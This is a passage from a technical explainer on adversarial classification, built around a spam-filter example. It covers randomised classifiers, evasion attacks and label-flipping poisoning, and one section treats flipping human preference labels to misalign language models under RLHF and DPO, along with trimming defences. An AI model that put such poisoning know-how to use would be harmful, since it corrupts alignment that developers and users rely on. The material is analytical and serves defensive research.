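Fathony and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most the value of the game, provided that the true label probabilities satisfy the constraint. The proof is short because the game already allows for the worst distribution that satisfies the constraint. The bound doesn't apply if the true probabilities violate it. If every email in the example became legitimate, the randomised rule would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

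An exact match is also unlikely, since averages from a finite sample differ from the true ones. Farnia and Tse therefore allow the adversary some slack in the match. In training, this slack becomes a penalty on large feature weights, the usual way to prevent overfitting. For a fixed slack and under some conditions on the data, learning from *n* examples raises the worst-case loss by at most an amount proportional to 1/√*n*.

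In 2016 Farnia and Tse also tested their classifier, the "maximum entropy machine", on six two-class data sets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. On four of the data sets it had the lowest error of six methods, sometimes tied. On census data ("adult") it had 17% error and the SVM 22%, but on chess endgames it had 7% and the SVM 3%. Nobody changed the test labels, so these results don't show how the classifier would do against an adversary.

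### Minimax risk classifiers since 2025

Since 2020, Mazuelas and colleagues have developed a related family called minimax risk classifiers. In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025), the adversary chooses a joint distribution of inputs and labels whose averages are close to those of the training data, so it can change the mix of inputs as well as the labels.

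The obstacle for these classifiers has been computation. With *k* classes, the training problem has 2^*k* − 1 constraints for each example, or 1,023 for ten classes. Bondugula and colleagues start with a few constraints, solve the problem, add constraints that the solution violates, and repeat. They treat the features in a similar way. On the MNIST digits, this cut the training time from about 50 hours to 42 minutes. It also made training possible on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, although that took 27 hours. The gain was only about twofold on text data with tens of thousands of features.

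Bondugula and colleagues state a deterministic final rule, which predicts the class with the highest score. *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (2025), which extends the method to a sequence of changing tasks, writes the rule as a probability *h*(*y*|*x*) for each class, so the chance of error is 1 − *h*(*y*|*x*). The choice can affect the guarantee. In the link example, rounding each prediction to the more likely class gives the filter that always predicts "spam", which raises the worst-case error from 37.5% to 50%. With two classes, rounding can at most double the error, because wherever the rounded answer is wrong, the randomised rule was wrong with probability at least one half.

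Other recent versions keep the structure but change the limit or the loss. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) defines the set of allowed distributions using the training samples and a collection of simple base rules. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) replaces the error count with a family of losses ranging from mean absolute error to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training neural networks. Its bound on the classifier's loss again holds only if the true distribution lies in the allowed set.

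### When the owner knows how accurate the filters are

Another way to limit the labels is to use several rules of thumb whose accuracies the owner knows, at least roughly. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (An and Dasgupta, 2024) studies a game of this kind that Balsubramani and Freund proposed in 2015. The data points are fixed, and the adversary may choose any labels consistent with the known accuracies.

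Even a little knowledge of this kind can rule out most labellings. Ten emails have 1,024 possible labellings, but only 56 remain if filter A makes at most two errors. If filter B also makes at most two errors and disagrees with A on four emails, exactly one filter is wrong on each of those four. Each filter must therefore make two errors on the disputed emails and none on the other six. The adversary can only choose which two of the four disputed emails A gets wrong, which leaves 6 labellings.

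The owner can copy A and make exactly two errors. No strategy guarantees fewer, because an adversary that picks one of the six labellings at random makes each disputed label equally likely to take either value. The owner doesn't need to randomise here, since the limit makes the labels change together.

An and Dasgupta measure performance by log loss instead of errors. The owner reports a probability for each label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one. They prove that the best report is the allowed distribution with the highest ordinary entropy, which in this example means 50% for each disputed email. The owner publishes that probability instead of drawing an answer from it, so there is no draw to keep hidden.

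### Choosing a classifier and keeping one

| Setting | Limit on the adversary | Guarantee | Where the owner randomises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of labels | None | 50% error with two classes | On every email |
| Expert advice | None, but the owner sees each label afterwards | Expected errors within √(T ln N / 2) of the best expert's | Where the experts disagree |
| Farnia and Tse; Fathony and colleagues | Mix of inputs fixed, averages match the training data | Error at most the game's value, if the true labels satisfy the limit | With two classes, where the scores differ by less than 1 |
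| Bondugula and colleagues | Averages over inputs and labels close to the training data | The same, if the true distribution satisfies the limit | Nowhere in the form they state |
| An and Dasgupta | Labels consistent with the rules' known accuracies | Log loss at most the game's value, if the true labels satisfy the limit | Nowhere, since the owner reports a probability |

In each of these settings the owner chooses predictions with the adversary in mind. The owner of a fixed classifier has already chosen, perhaps without considering an adversary, and Ortega and Legg's environment reacts to that choice. A minimax guarantee for a newly trained classifier therefore doesn't carry over to an existing one.

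The same limits can still help assess an existing classifier. For a fixed filter, the expected error and the averages that the adversary must preserve are both linear functions of the label probabilities. Finding the worst case is therefore a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For the filter that always predicts "spam", solving it would give the 50% error in the table of link counts, compared with 37.5% on the training labels.

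That figure is relevant only if the adversary has a reason to respect the limit. In the minimax papers, the averages describe what the owner has learned from the training data about a fixed distribution. Someone who changes labels after deployment has no reason to preserve those averages unless the owner monitors them for changes.

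## Does randomising also help when the adversary moves the inputs?

Against a deterministic classifier, moving an input and changing its label can have exactly the same effect. A spam email that the filter used to catch adds one error whether the sender rewrites it to score below the boundary or somebody changes its label. The two attacks differ in which emails the adversary can use. A sender can change an email's score only so far before the message no longer works as spam, so the filter still catches emails that start far above the boundary.

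For example, suppose each input is a single number and two equally common classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1. The boundary is at 0, and the adversary can move any input by up to *r*. An input from the upper class ends up on the wrong side if it started below *r*, so the error rate for that class is Φ(*r* − 1), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The lower class has the same error rate by symmetry.

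| Reach *r* | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 84.1% |

With a reach of 1, the classifier gets every input within 1 of the boundary wrong, which is 47.7% of all inputs. Another 2.3% of inputs lie further out and were already wrong. A label-changing adversary under a KL penalty has no sharp cutoff. The log-odds of the upper class at *x* are 2*x* in this example, so an adversary of strength λ = 2 makes the label more likely wrong than right within the same distance of the boundary, but it also changes some labels further away.

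The owner can defend against moved inputs by giving every input the same answer. Moving the inputs then has no effect, and the error is 50% whatever the adversary's reach. This defence would be useless against changed labels, because an adversary who could choose the labels freely would raise the error to 100%.

Randomising does not help in this example. If *r* is below 1, the adversary can move both classes towards each other by *r*. The lowest possible error on the two shifted curves is Φ(*r* − 1), and the boundary at 0 already achieves it. If *r* is 1 or more, the adversary can make the two curves coincide, so no classifier can guarantee an error below 50%, and always giving the same answer achieves 50%.

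### One move against several classifiers

When the owner secretly draws one of two filters, no label can make both wrong about an email they disagree on. An adversary who moves inputs must instead commit to one version of the email, which may or may not fool both filters.

If two filters use the same spam score, one with its boundary at 4 and the other at 5, any rewriting that gets a spam email past the first also gets it past the second. Choosing between them at random therefore can't beat always using the better one.

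*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where randomising helps. Translated to email, half of all messages are legitimate and sit at position 0 on a line. The other half are spam, split evenly between positions −1 and 1. Filter A marks everything below −½ as spam, filter B marks everything above ½ as spam, and the adversary can move any message by up to 1.

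| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 25% | 100% |
| A or B, by a fair coin | 25% | 75% |
| Never mark anything as spam | 50% | 50% |

Against A alone, the adversary moves the legitimate messages to −1 and the spam at −1 to 0. A already misses the spam at 1. Against the coin, the adversary can still move all the spam to 0, where both filters miss it. But a legitimate message moved to −1 is misclassified only by A, and one moved to 1 only by B, so half of the legitimate messages are classified correctly.

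If the adversary always moved legitimate messages to 1, the owner could switch to A permanently and reduce the error to 50%. The adversary can prevent this by flipping its own coin to choose the direction. Meunier and colleagues prove that when both sides may randomise, it makes no difference who commits first, so the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium. Against a classifier that is already fixed, though, randomising doesn't help the adversary, because it can do just as well by picking the single most damaging move for each input.

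The general rule comes from Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. For each input, they take the probability of drawing a classifier that some move can fool, and subtract the largest probability of drawing a classifier that any one move can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. Then

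error of the mixture under attack = average error of its members under attack − average gap.

In the example, the members average 100%. The gap is 50% on the legitimate messages and 0% on the spam, so it averages 25%. Subtracting this from 100% gives the 75% in the table.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives a simple rule for two classifiers. Let *p* be the share of inputs on which the adversary can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same move. Mixing beats the better classifier only if *p* is larger than the difference between their error rates under attack. When it is, the best mixture uses each classifier with probability 1/2. Mixing a good classifier with a poor one therefore rarely helps.

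### When a deterministic classifier does as well

In the last row of the email table, a deterministic filter that never marks anything as spam has a lower error under attack than the coin. More generally, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well against moved inputs.

Their proof converts the randomised classifier into a family of deterministic ones. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the randomised classifier labels *x* as spam. For each threshold *t* between 0 and 1, define a filter that marks *x* as spam whenever *s*(*x*) is above *t*. A spammer's best move against the randomised classifier is to wherever *s* is lowest, which is also the best move against every one of these filters. If *s* takes only finitely many values, the average error of the filters over all *t* therefore equals the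 error of the randomised classifier, so the best filter does at least as well as the randomised classifier.

When a coin toss chooses between A and B, *s* is ½ beyond the two boundaries and 0 between them. For *t* below ½, the filter marks everything beyond the boundaries as spam, so it makes no errors without an attack and misclassifies everything under attack. For *t* of ½ or more, it marks nothing as spam, and its error is 50% with or without an attack. Averaged over *t*, the error under attack is 75%, as expected.

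The argument fails when the adversary changes labels, because no single label is worst for every threshold. Where *s* is ½, the label "legitimate" makes the low-threshold filters wrong, and the label "spam" makes the high-threshold ones wrong. Randomising can therefore be essential against changed labels even though, with two classes, it is unnecessary against moved inputs.

Randomising is unnecessary only if the owner can use the deterministic replacement. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give a two-class example in which every linear classifier has an error of at least 1/3 under attack, while an even mixture of two linear classifiers has an error of 1/4. The deterministic classifier that matches the mixture is a weighted vote, which need not be linear, so randomising can make up for a restricted choice of classifiers. They show that mixing finitely many classifiers brings no gain if,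 for any two classifiers in the family, the family also contains one that marks as spam exactly the inputs that at least one of them marks, and one that marks exactly the inputs that both mark.

With three or more classes the theorem no longer holds. Suppose three messages from different classes, say personal mail, newsletters and spam, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. With a reach of 1, the adversary can move any two of them to the midpoint between them, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier has to pick one answer at each midpoint, and it protects a message only if it answers with that message's class at both of the message's midpoints. It can therefore protect at most one of the three, so its error is at least 2/3. A classifier that flips a coin at each midpoint between the two classes that can be moved there has an error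 of 1/2.

Two classes can't produce such a triangle, because two of the three messages would share a class and only messages of different classes conflict. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study the general problem for discrete data. They identify three conditions on the arrangement of the data that are necessary for randomising to help, and construct several distributions where randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error. How often real data meet these conditions is a separate question.

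### An adversary who pays to move

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, with two classes, a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. This earlier result seems to contradict the two-class theorem, but it assumes an adversary that is penalised either for each input it moves or for how far it moves the input.

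If the adversary faces a penalty for moving inputs, it moves only those it can get across the boundary. In the bell-curve example with a reach of 0.5, it moves the upper-class inputs between 0 and 0.5 below 0, and the lower-class inputs between -0.5 and 0 above 0. The strip from 0 to 0.5 then contains only lower-class inputs, so the owner wants to change the answer there, and the adversary then wants to change its attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that for this reason their game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist, because the adversary loses nothing by moving every input 0.5 towards the boundary, and the owner then has no reason to change anything. Pinot and colleagues consider this equilibrium trivial because a real attacker would not make moves that achieve nothing.

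Samuel Rota Bulò and colleagues had already studied randomised games of this kind in 2017. In their "randomised prediction games", both the classifier and the attacker draw their strategies at random. Pinot and colleagues note that the earlier game-theoretic papers restricted the game so that classical theorems would apply, for instance by allowing only finitely many strategies.

Pinot and colleagues improve on a deterministic classifier by mixing it with a second classifier, the best response to the attack on the first. In the bell-curve example, the second classifier gives the opposite answer to the original within 0.5 of the boundary. Suppose the owner uses the original with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and each input the adversary moves lowers its score by half an error. The errors are then as follows.

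| Classifier | No attack | Adversary who pays | Adversary who moves for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 70/30 mixture | 17.6% | 17.6% | 32.1% |

No move raises the chance of an error on the mixture by more than 0.4, which is less than the penalty of 0.5, so an adversary who faces the penalty doesn't attack at all. An adversary who can move inputs without penalty still attacks, and does slightly better than before. The two theorems are therefore compatible, because randomising can deter an adversary who is penalised for each move, even in a two-class problem where it doesn't help against one who isn't. Randomising works similarly in the label-changing game, by making a change of label less worthwhile.

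### From 55% to 41%

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They trained the first on images altered by an attack, a method called adversarial training, and the second on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the second classifier with probability 0.2. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, within a fixed limit. Against the mixture, it used the average loss of the two classifiers. Accuracy under this attack was 0.55 for the mixture and 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, the mixture's accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.80 against 0.83.

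The gain disappeared under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that an attack that follows the average loss can miss moves that work. Suppose moving an image 1 unit north would fool the first classifier and moving it 1 unit east would fool the second. An adversary that can move the image up to 1.2 units can fool either one. But if it follows the average loss, it moves the image north-east, 0.85 units in each direction, and fools neither.

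Their attack, ARC, takes the classifiers in turn, starting with the most probable. It looks for a change to the input that would fool each one, and keeps the change if the expected accuracy of the whole mixture does not go up. When they rebuilt the mixture with a small network on CIFAR-10, it had 61.1% accuracy under the averaged attack and 40.7% under ARC. The first classifier alone had 45.7%. The mixture also did worse than its first classifier in the other nine comparisons on CIFAR-10, which covered five network designs and two ways of measuring distance. When they used ARC to set the probability of using each classifier, the best choice was to use the first one every time.

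The condition on *p* explains much of this. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 analysis, an adversary could fool the second classifier on every image. If it can fool the first on 54%, mixing helps only if *p* is above 46%. On nearly all the images where the first classifier is vulnerable, the move that fools it would therefore have to leave the second classifier's answer correct. This is hard to achieve because moves that fool one network often fool another.

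The same paper's training method accounts for this by training each new classifier on images altered to attack the whole mixture so far, including the new classifier, so that no member is defenceless. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five small networks reached 47.4% accuracy under ARC, compared with 42.0% for a single network, and was also more accurate on unaltered images. This is better evidence than the 2020 result because the attack was designed for mixtures, although a stronger attack could still lower the figure.

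The gain is far below what mixing could achieve in principle. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a mixture of *k* classifiers with equal errors can at best divide the error by *k*. If all five networks were as good as the single one, the lowest possible error would be about 12%, but the actual mixture had 53%. A deterministic combination of four networks did about as well as a random draw from four (46.3% and 46.4%), but the draw ran only one network per image instead of four.

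### Drawing and voting since 2024

More recent work often still uses randomness, but without a random draw kept secret from the adversary. The theoretical paper *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) names two broad approaches to robustness against moved inputs: randomised smoothing and adversarial training.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. With enough copies, the answer is practically always the same, so the defence does not rely on hiding the random noise from the adversary. According to the paper, smoothing adds a lot of error when the classifier is not linear, and adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack that the developer anticipated.

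*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) turns a randomised classifier into a deterministic one by drawing many sets of random numbers in advance and taking a majority vote. With enough draws, the error under attack stays close to that of the randomised classifier. One reason to do this is that in critical decisions the same input should always get the same answer.

A majority vote among several models can also do better than drawing one at random. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) analyses majority votes among different models that are about equally accurate. If an attack fools each of three models independently 30% of the time, it fools the majority only 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for a model drawn at random. Independence is a strong assumption, and an adversary who targets the vote will try to fool several models at once.

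Random draws have a further weakness if the attacker can try again. If each copy of a spam message faces a fresh draw and has a 30% chance of getting past the filter, a spammer who sends ten copies gets at least one through 97% of the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention this kind of attacker but leave it out of their analysis, which concerns the average error. Researchers still study random draws, and Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, list classifier randomisation among the subjects of their work on evasion.

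### When the class changes and the prediction does not

So far the moved input has kept its true class. An adversary can also alter an input so that its true class changes while the prediction stays the same. For example, someone might replace only the bank account number in a genuine emailed invoice. The email is now fraudulent, but a filter that ignores small edits will still pass it.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) calls these invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier fails to react to a change that matters. They are the input attacks most like the label-changing game, since the correct answer changes while the prediction stays the same, but the adversary has to alter the input to change the answer.

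Defending against ordinary moves can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from handwritten digits, including a "3" that becomes a "5" when 20 pixels change.

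Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change within a set limit could alter its correct prediction. They then altered images within that limit to try to change the digit itself, and asked people what they saw. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated method, but on only 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held throughout, but it ensured only that the prediction would stay the same, even if the correct label changed.

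The limit is set in pixel distance, but two images of different digits can be closer together than two images of the same digit. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a distance measure that always matches the true classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They experimented on simple digits because those were the only images for which developers had made classifiers robust to sizeable changes.

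Randomising works here much as it does against changed labels, but a classifier that noticed the new account number would do better.

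## What changes if the classifier is trained on the flipped labels?

Most papers on "label-flipping attacks" study an adversary who changes labels before the classifier exists. The adversary picks which training labels to flip, the learner fits a classifier to the altered labels, and the damage is that classifier's error on clean data. If *z* is the true labelling of the training data and *z*′ the altered one, the adversary solves

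maximise, over *z*′ with at most *m* flips, the clean error of *c*(*z*′),

where *c*(*z*′) is the classifier with the lowest training loss on the labels *z*′.

Training on the flipped labels creates a two-level optimisation problem, because to judge a set of flips, the adversary must work out how the learner would respond to them. With a fixed classifier there is no inner problem, and flipping a label changes the error count only at that input. The order of play also differs. In Ortega and Legg's game the environment reacts to the classifier, whereas here the learner reacts to the adversary by training on the labels as if they were correct.

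In this example, a learner trains on 100 emails, ten at each of the scores 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, where every email scoring above 5 is spam. It picks the whole-number boundary that makes the fewest training errors, which is 5 on clean labels. The table compares the effect of well-placed flips of these training labels with that of the same number of flips against a fixed boundary at 5. Both are measured on 100 test emails with the same scores.

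| Flips | Fixed boundary: error against flipped test labels | Retrained boundary: error on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 6% | 10% |
| 11 | 11% | 20% |

If the adversary relabels four of the ten emails at 5.5 as legitimate, a boundary at 5 makes four training errors and a boundary at 6 makes six, so the learner keeps the boundary at 5. If the adversary relabels six, the boundary at 5 makes six errors and the boundary at 6 makes four, so the learner moves it to 6. The filter then passes all spam that scores 5.5, including emails like the four that the adversary did not relabel.

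The choice of flips also matters much more when the filter is trained on the flipped labels. Against a fixed filter with 95% accuracy, ten random flips did almost as much damage as ten chosen ones. With the trained filter, six random flips would almost never all land on the same score, so the boundary would stay where it was.

These papers assume that the altered labels are wrong, so the retrained filter really does mishandle mail, even if every later record is accurate.

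### From support vector machines to shared training

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces this line of work to Battista Biggio and colleagues, who poisoned support vector machines in 2011 by flipping training labels, both at random and by deliberate choice. They found that flipping a well-chosen subset of labels could do damage even when the learner used a robust training method. Xiao and colleagues introduced another attack on support vector machines in 2012, and Zhang and Zhu used game theory to analyse such attacks in 2017.

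More recent work compares label flips with more powerful attacks. In distributed training, each worker computes a gradient, the change to the model indicated by its own data, and a server combines the gradients. A malicious worker who can only flip labels is limited to gradients that real examples with wrong labels would produce, whereas a more powerful attacker can send any gradient. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, asked how much of the damage remains under this limit.

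Their attacker controls a fraction *k* of the examples in each round of training and may flip the labels of a fraction *b* of those, so it can flip at most *k* × *b* of all the labels. Each round, the attacker sees the current model and chooses new flips to turn the combined gradient away from its honest direction. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, they prove that their choice of flips is the best for any single round, but they don't establish which flips would be best over a whole training run.

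In two-class experiments, a budget of 0.1% of the labels reduced accuracy by about 6%, and 25% reduced it to the level of random guessing. Ten-class experiments used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, with results averaged over six runs. Chosen flips generally did more damage than the same number of random flips, both for logistic regression and for a small neural network. For a given budget, access to more examples helped the attacker more than permission to flip a larger share of them, because it gave a wider choice of labels to flip.

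An attacker who chooses again in each round which labels to flip is considerably stronger than one who corrupts a stored data set once, before training. To make the comparison with gradient attacks fair, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi used the stronger attacker, so their figures probably overstate the damage that tampering once could do.

The comparison used a gradient attack called Little Is Enough, in which malicious workers send updates that differ from the honest average by an amount small enough to look plausible. To resist such workers, the server took either the median of the updates in each coordinate or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 10% of values. With corrupted fractions from 5% to 45%, label flipping did nearly as much damage as the gradient attack.

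This is a weaker result than the title suggests. Little Is Enough is one gradient attack, and its updates have to look plausible, so it doesn't show the most damage an unrestricted gradient attack could do. The trimmed mean drops 10% of updates at each end, so it can't remove all the malicious ones once more than 10% of workers are malicious and push the same way. Most of the tested range is beyond what that defence could handle.

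Flipped labels are hard to detect from the updates that workers send to the server. On normalised data, the attacker's gradients were on average 0.04% to 2.8% larger than those of honest workers, so a server that only looks for unusually large updates would miss them.

### Flipped preferences in language models

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons, in which a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Flipping the label swaps the preferred and rejected answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how flipping comparisons on a single topic teaches the reward model the wrong preferences for that topic.

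Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculated how much effect a single flip can have in a simplified case. Their model is log-linear, meaning the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

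In such a model, flipping a comparison changes the gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the model has learned so far. Ordinary logistic regression has the same property. Its gradient for one email is

(predicted probability of spam − label) × features,

so changing the label from 0 to 1 always subtracts exactly one copy of the features. For DPO, the length of the change is at most 2β. (This β sets how closely training ties the model to its starting point and is unrelated to the environment's inverse temperature.)

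This gives a simple lower bound on the number of flips. Suppose the adversary wants training to settle on a target model, and let G be the length of the clean data's gradient there. The flips have to cancel that gradient, so the adversary needs at least G/(2β) of them. With β = 0.1 and G = 20, that means at least 100 flips. The true number may be much higher, because the available comparisons may not add up to the right direction. Deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard in general.

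Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, derive lower and upper bounds on the minimum number of label flips an attack needs. They also show that existing attacks often use more flips than necessary, especially when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. A defender who judges the danger by how many flips known attacks use may therefore underestimate it.

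The fixed effect of a flip also suggests a defence, which Yang, Xu and Lai develop in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The size of a flip's effect depends only on the two answers, not on which one the label prefers, so the developer can calculate it without knowing whether anyone has flipped the label. If at most K labels may be wrong, the developer removes the K comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives less weight to the most influential ones, and neither version tries to identify the flipped labels.

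They prove a bound on how far the gradient can then be from the one that the full clean data would give. The bound adds the loss from discarding good comparisons to the effect of any flips that remain. In its explicit form, though, it doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Let S be the sum of the K largest effects and N the number of comparisons. Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N. The explicit bound for the trimmed data is

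S/N + Kδ/N + Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the largest effect among the comparisons that remain. This is never smaller than S/N.

The case for trimming therefore depends on how much the discarded comparisons affect the model. If they move it in roughly the same direction as the rest, removing them does little harm, and the real deviation can be well below the bound. Yang, Xu and Lai say that the theorem doesn't rank the methods. In their experiments, removing comparisons helped most when the flips were concentrated on the influential ones.

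Both papers concentrate on log-linear models, and large language models are not log-linear. In a general network, the effect of a flip changes as training proceeds, so the developer can't calculate it once in advance. The defence paper includes only preliminary experiments with small nonlinear models.

### Correcting suspicious labels

An older approach, label sanitisation, tries to correct bad labels before training. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, compare each training example with its nearest neighbours and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, give the example that label. An email that scores 9 and is labelled "legitimate" would probably become spam again, because nearly everything around it is spam. The method is suited to attacks that flip labels far from the boundary, where many learners are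 most sensitive to a wrong label. It can fail near the boundary. In the example with six flips at 5.5, suppose the method looks at the nine nearest neighbours and requires 60% agreement. Each of the four remaining spam emails has six neighbours labelled "legitimate" and three labelled "spam", so the method relabels all four as legitimate, leaving all ten emails with the wrong label. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, note that sanitisation is often not enough against a powerful enough adversary.

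### A vote over random labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues' own defence doesn't try to find the flipped labels either. For each prediction, it certifies a number of training labels that an adversary could flip without changing that prediction. In principle, it works as follows:

1. Flip every training label independently with a small probability *q*, train a classifier on the result, and record its prediction for the email in question.
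2. Consider all the ways the random flips could turn out, and let *p* be the probability of the most likely prediction. That prediction is the final answer.
3. Use *p* and *q* to work out how many adversarial flips could not change the answer.

The last step uses the KL divergence again. The noisy version of a label keeps its recorded value with probability 1 − *q* and takes the other with probability *q*. If the adversary flips the recorded label, these two probabilities swap, which is a departure of

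(1 − 2*q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*] nats.

For *r* flips, the departure is *r* times as large. Training can't make the two distributions of labels easier to tell apart, so the distribution of predictions departs by at most the same amount. To change the final answer, the adversary has to bring *p* down to one half, which takes at least

−½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)] nats.

This is the KL budget calculation from the fixed classifier, where raising a 5% error to 50% took 0.83 nats. The answer is therefore safe as long as

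*r*(1 − 2*q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*] ≤ −½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose 95% of the vote favours "spam". With *q* = 0.4, each adversarial flip counts as 0.081 nats, so the answer withstands 10 flips. With *q* = 0.1, each counts as 1.76 nats, and the formula doesn't certify any. More noise hides each adversarial flip better, but it also makes the classifiers worse and the vote closer. The paper's tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

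Training thousands of classifiers for each prediction would be slow and too imprecise. To certify 23 flips with *q* = 0.0001, the simple formula requires the losing side's share of the vote to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which no practical amount of sampling could confirm. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for an email is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The random flips turn the score into a weighted sum of independent coin tosses, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, gives an upper limit on the probability that the sum falls on the other side of the boundary. The classifier can use features from a deep network, as long as the network didn't learn them from the labels under attack.

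The randomness is therefore used only to design and analyse the training. The final algorithm draws no random numbers, so the same email always gets the same answer. Unlike the randomised predictions discussed earlier, this defence has no random draw to hide, and the certificate holds even if the adversary knows *q*, the training method and the final classifier. But the final classifier is deterministic, and the vote does not protect it against an adversary who changes test labels.

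Dogfish is a task of telling dogs from fish, with 1,800 training images. In an undefended network, flipping at most 23 training labels (1.3%) was enough to change the prediction for more than 99% of the test images. The attacker could choose different flips for each image, so this doesn't mean that a single set of 23 flips would change all those predictions. With *q* = 0.0001, the paper's defended classifier was correct on 81.3% of the test images with a certificate for 23 flips.

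On CIFAR-10, the defence correctly classified half of the test images and certified them against 175 flips among 50,000 labels. But it reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, its accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

A filter that always predicts "spam" could certify any number of flips, so the authors count only predictions that are both correct and certified.

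### Votes over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) improved on these figures within months by dropping the noise. The method splits the training labels into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so a flip can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leading class to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two, so the result can withstand a number of flips equal to about half the gap. If 600 classifiers vote "spam" and 400 vote "legitimate", up to about 100 flips can't change the result.

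All the classifiers can share features learned from the unlabelled images, since this adversary changes only labels. That keeps the vote accurate even when each part is small, as the results on CIFAR-10 show:

| Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

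The last figure compares with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues. On the ten MNIST digits, the median was 645 flips, while theirs was below 200. The number of parts limits how many flips can be certified. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 classifiers can't certify more than 500.

The calculation is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. If 50,000 labels are split into ten parts, each classifier is trained on 5,000, and changing its vote will usually take many more flips than one. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) showed how to calculate the exact number of flips needed for sufficiently wide neural networks, but the method could handle only a few hundred training examples.

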